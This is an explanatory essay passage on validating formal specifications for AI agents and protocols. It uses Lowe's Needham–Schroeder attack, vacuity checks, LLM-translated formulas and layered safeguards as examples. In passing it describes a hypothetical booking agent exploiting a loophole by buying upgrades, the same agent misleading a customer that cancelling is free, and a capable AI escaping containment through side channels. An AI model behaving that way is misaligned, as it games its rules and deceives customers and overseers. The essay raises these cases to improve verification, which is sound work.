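| Non-injective agreement | Alice also had the expected role, and they agree on certain data | The customer meant this reservation and this fee |
| Agreement | Each of Bob's runs also matches a different run of Alice's | Each cancellation has its own confirmation |

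The protocol guarantees Bob that Alice was recently active, but not weak agreement, because Alice may have been talking to somebody else.

Whether this is a flaw is debatable. According to Syverson and Cervesato, a careful reading of the 1978 paper indicates that weak agreement for Bob was not one of its goals, and nobody ever deployed the protocol. The security researcher Dieter Gollmann saw no flaw if Bob only wants to hear from Alice, but a clear one if he wants a secure channel to her. Gollmann also argued that many newly discovered attacks reveal disagreements about what a protocol is for, rather than subtle errors in it.

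This defence works less well for the 1989 analysis, because Burrows and colleagues suggested that Alice and Bob could use their secret numbers to sign later messages. Lowe points out that if Bob were a bank, the intruder could then order a transfer from Alice's account.

The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice notices if the reply comes from anyone other than the person she contacted. In 1995, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, and set aside attacks that depend on the encryption method. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) describes finding the attack with a model checker, which then found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system. Lowe also proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

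Similarly, a booking agent might apply a customer's confirmation to the wrong reservation if the customer only says "yes". A confirmation that names the reservation and the fee is harder to misapply.

### Properties that hold trivially

Engineers have several ways to catch such mistakes before relying on a proof. One is to check whether the property holds only because the situation it describes never arises. The aircraft rule discussed earlier requires the agent to believe it should turn right whenever it believes an object is approaching. An agent with a disconnected sensor satisfies this rule because it never believes anything is approaching.

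To detect this, the verifier can replace the second half of the rule with "false" and run the proof again. The new rule holds only if the agent never believes an object is approaching. If the proof still succeeds, the original result is not evidence of how the agent avoids collisions.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose one contract for the lookup tool guarantees that it always returns a booking, and another that it returns nothing for an unknown number. If the model allows a lookup with an unknown number, the verifier can prove any property of what happens next. A quick test is to have the verifier try to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, at that point in the plan.

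### Traces that people have already judged

Another check is to collect some traces, have people decide which ones are acceptable, and compare their verdicts with the formula's. The airline's lookup rule requires only that an earlier lookup of the same reservation precede each cancellation. Suppose that the airline also has a tool that lists all of a customer's bookings in full:

| Trace | What the airline wants | What the formula does |
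|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123, receive the details, cancel RES123 | Accept | Accepts |
| Look up RES123, receive an error, cancel RES123 | Reject | Accepts |
| Look up RES123, wait while the customer changes the flight on the website, cancel RES123 | Reject | Accepts |
| List all the customer's bookings with full details, cancel RES123 | Accept | Rejects |

The engineers can easily handle the trace with the error by adding a condition on the lookup's result. They can also let the listing tool count as a lookup. But the agent's log doesn't record what the customer does on the website, so no formula over that log can distinguish the third trace from the first. The airline has to either add website changes to the log or require a new lookup immediately before each cancellation. A new lookup still leaves a short interval in which the booking could change.

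Acceptable traces matter as much as bad ones when checking a specification, because it can be too strict. Syverson and Cervesato describe a very strong definition of a correct protocol run, which requires the whole series of messages to occur as specified. By this definition, a run fails if the network delays one of two messages from a server so that they arrive in the wrong order. Researchers have debated whether such failures are attacks in any practical sense.

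People can judge only a limited number of traces, but a computer can generate many more. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software library that searches for inputs on which a program violates a property, and estimates that about a million developers use it. Its users state what should always be true and test the program against that, without writing a full specification. A similar tool could search for unusual traces that satisfy the airline's formula and show them to staff.

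### Changing the model

Engineers can also change the agent model or the environment model in a way that ought to matter, and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the property or the logic is missing something.

The belief logic fails one such test. Einar Snekkenes studied a protocol in which a central computer collects readings from sensors. In one version, an intruder can make a sensor answer the same query repeatedly, then choose which answer to pass on. Reversing the last two messages prevents this, but the logic gives the same result for both versions. In 1991, Snekkenes proved more generally that if the logic shows that a protocol achieves some goal, it also shows this for any insecure protocol with the same messages in a different order.

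The logic does respond to some other changes. Burrows and colleagues analysed a draft of X.509, a standard for secure communication, which suggested that recipients needn't check the timestamp on the first message of its three-message version. Without that check, the logic shows only that the sender once said the message, not that they still believe it. The analysis exposed a real opportunity to replay old messages.

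For the booking agent, the engineers could make these changes to a plan that satisfies the lookup rule:

- Move the lookup after the cancellation. The proof fails, as it should.
- Look up a different reservation. The proof fails again.
- Look up the right reservation but ignore the result. The proof still succeeds.

The last result shows that the formula leaves out the rule's purpose. The airline wanted the agent to work from the actual record, but the formula only requires the agent to request it. To express the purpose, the engineers would need a rule about how the record affects the decision, such as "cancel only if the record shows that the booking is active". They probably wouldn't notice this by rereading the original formula, because it faithfully translates "look it up first".

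### Asking people about the consequences

Formulas are hard to read, but some of their consequences are easy to understand. Engineers can derive these and ask the people who wanted the rule whether they accept them. For example, airline staff could answer these questions without knowing any logic:

- May the agent look up a booking once and cancel it three weeks later?
- May it ask for confirmation once and then cancel three bookings?
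- May it buy an upgrade in order to make a ticket cancellable?

Under the airline's formulas, the answer to the third question is yes if the agent completes the other required checks. Staff who saw the question would presumably have objected before the agent found the loophole.

Showing people the assumptions behind a proof is also useful. When Burrows and colleagues analysed a protocol by Raphael Yahalom, they had to assume that one of its random numbers was a shared secret. This surprised Yahalom, who had intended the number only to show that messages were recent. Burrows and colleagues then proposed a variant that didn't need the number to be secret.

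The limitation is that someone has to choose which of a formula's infinitely many consequences to show. That person may overlook the same cases as the person who wrote the formula, such as upgrades, and then nobody will ask about them.

### Proving a larger system correct

A different approach is to prove more. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Adam Chlipala considers a program and the compiler that translates it for the hardware. Separate teams might verify the two, each with its own definition of the programming language. Suppose the program tries to read the 101st element of a list of 100. Under the programmers' definition, this might return a safe default value, while under the compiler's, it might be an error that permits any behaviour, including removing the program's safety checks. Both proofs would be valid, but the combined system could still be dangerous.

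If the engineers instead try to prove a single theorem about the program, compiler and hardware together, as in Chlipala's earlier example of C, this disagreement prevents them from finishing the proof. Either the compiler's proof fails because the compiler can't provide what the language definition guarantees, or the program's proof fails because the definition guarantees too little. Once the theorem is proved, people have to trust only the specification at the top, which states what the whole system should do, and the one at the bottom, which describes what the hardware is built from.

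Chlipala and colleagues have done this for a lightbulb that people control over the internet, with a proof that covers all of its digital parts. A later project verified the software of a garage-door opener, including the cryptography that lets only the owner open the door.

The same approach could have exposed the problem with the Needham–Schroeder protocol. A proof that a bank moves Alice's money only on her instructions would have to establish that Alice was talking to the bank. The protocol guarantees only that she was recently active, so the larger proof would have failed if the model had included dishonest users.

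Similarly, the airline could include the database in its proof. If the plan's contract requires the current record and the database may return yesterday's, the airline won't be able to prove that the database meets the contract. But the lookup rule would be at the top of this larger system, where nothing checks it, so the proof can't show that the rule doesn't require the agent to use the record.

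### When AI writes the specification

Writing formulas takes expertise, so many researchers have language models translate requirements from ordinary English. The result can be grammatical but wrong. For example, a model might translate "look up a reservation before cancelling it" as

□(lookup → ◇cancel)

which means that whenever the agent looks up a reservation, it must eventually cancel one. A customer who only wants to check a departure time would make the agent violate this rule.

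The best-known figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language. It checks whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one that people have supplied. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model given extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2% of its translations.

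Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", the lowest of their four ratings, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different. The numbers come from one benchmark in a narrow domain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The survey also covers a more recent experiment in which GPT-5 turned plans and requirements into formal models and formulas. A model checker then used these to judge whether each plan met its requirements, and scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the experimenters didn't verify that the formal models meant the right thing, and a mistranslation can still give the right verdict on the plans in a test.

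For translation into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found stronger evidence that leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time. Getting the meaning right is again harder. Some systems ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and others break long requirements into simpler pieces. Both methods reduce errors, but no study in the survey reports a rate of wrong meanings below 10% for open-ended tasks.

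An airline with a new rule also can't use Planetarium's method to check the translation, because it has no correct formula to compare with. It can still test the translation on judged traces. The mistranslation above would fail on the first conversation in which a customer keeps their booking.

### Levels of specification

Levels 3 and 6 of the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues came up earlier. The full ranking has eight levels:

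| Level | Specification | Possible version for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The airline states no rules |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | Staff read transcripts and flag bad ones |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model applies the policy manual |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | "Look up before cancelling" |
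| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks interpret some concepts | "Cancel only with consent", with a classifier for consent |
| 5 | A combination of parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts definitions of consent, identity and refund, and staff audit each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | A full definition of "never harm a customer" |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | Every customer's wishes in every situation |

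The ranking combines who writes the specification with how much it covers, so a specification can fit one level by authorship and another by coverage. The airline's 24 formulas cover limited properties, which fits level 3, but a language model drafted them and people audited them, which fits level 5.

Level 5 looks like the most practical route to broader specifications, because AI can write far more formulas than people can. But auditing each formula separately isn't enough. In the upgrade loophole, one formula correctly states that business-class tickets are cancellable, and an auditor could reasonably approve it. The problem appears only when the auditor considers how the agent could combine that rule with a tool for buying upgrades.

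AI might help with this too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two candidates give different answers. Suppose one candidate requires a lookup and another requires a successful lookup. An AI could produce a trace in which the lookup returns an error, and staff could choose between the candidates by deciding whether that trace should pass. This is much easier than comparing the formulas, but it doesn't help if both candidates contain the same mistake.

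### Closing the gap or adding layers

None of these checks guarantees that a specification matches what people want in the world. Advocates of formal verification disagree about whether to try to close this gap with more proof or to accept it and add other protections.

Steve Omohundro has told Quinn Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap than fully embrace defence in depth, which combines several imperfect protections. In his proposal with Max Tegmark, engineers would build simple devices, such as sensors and memory chips, and prove from physical laws that the devices meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems with their own proofs. The proposal starts at the physical level partly because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

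The most ambitious version would also derive the world model from physics, with a proof that each simplification is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are accurate enough for this in many domains, but expect the computation to be immensely difficult. They also acknowledge that a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

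Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving an AI safe relative to a world model leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the prover still has to convince others that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences that are safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That criticism doesn't apply to the narrower proposal, discussed earlier, of blocking a list of known pathogens.

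Dougherty also considers proof one layer among several, because attackers may still exploit the specification or use side channels, such as the time a computation takes. Dougherty expects specifications to work for programs that just compute an output from an input, but to be exploitable in areas such as human values or even mechanical engineering. Dougherty therefore wants to use proofs to harden widely used software, and to restrict a powerful AI to submitting code it can prove correct against a specification people supply. A sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape through a side channel, but hardened systems might slow it down.

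The case for layers seems stronger for a booking agent. Physics could support a proof that the airline's servers work as specified, but it doesn't determine when a customer has consented. Lowe made his discovery without better physics, by considering a participant whom the earlier analysis had left out. Threat modelling is meant to catch such omissions.

Layered safeguards may fail together. The airline could combine a verified lookup rule with a consent classifier and a 24-hour undo window. If the agent convinces a customer that cancelling is free, the customer clearly says yes, the classifier correctly reports consent, and the customer sees no reason to undo the cancellation until the fee appears on their bank statement.
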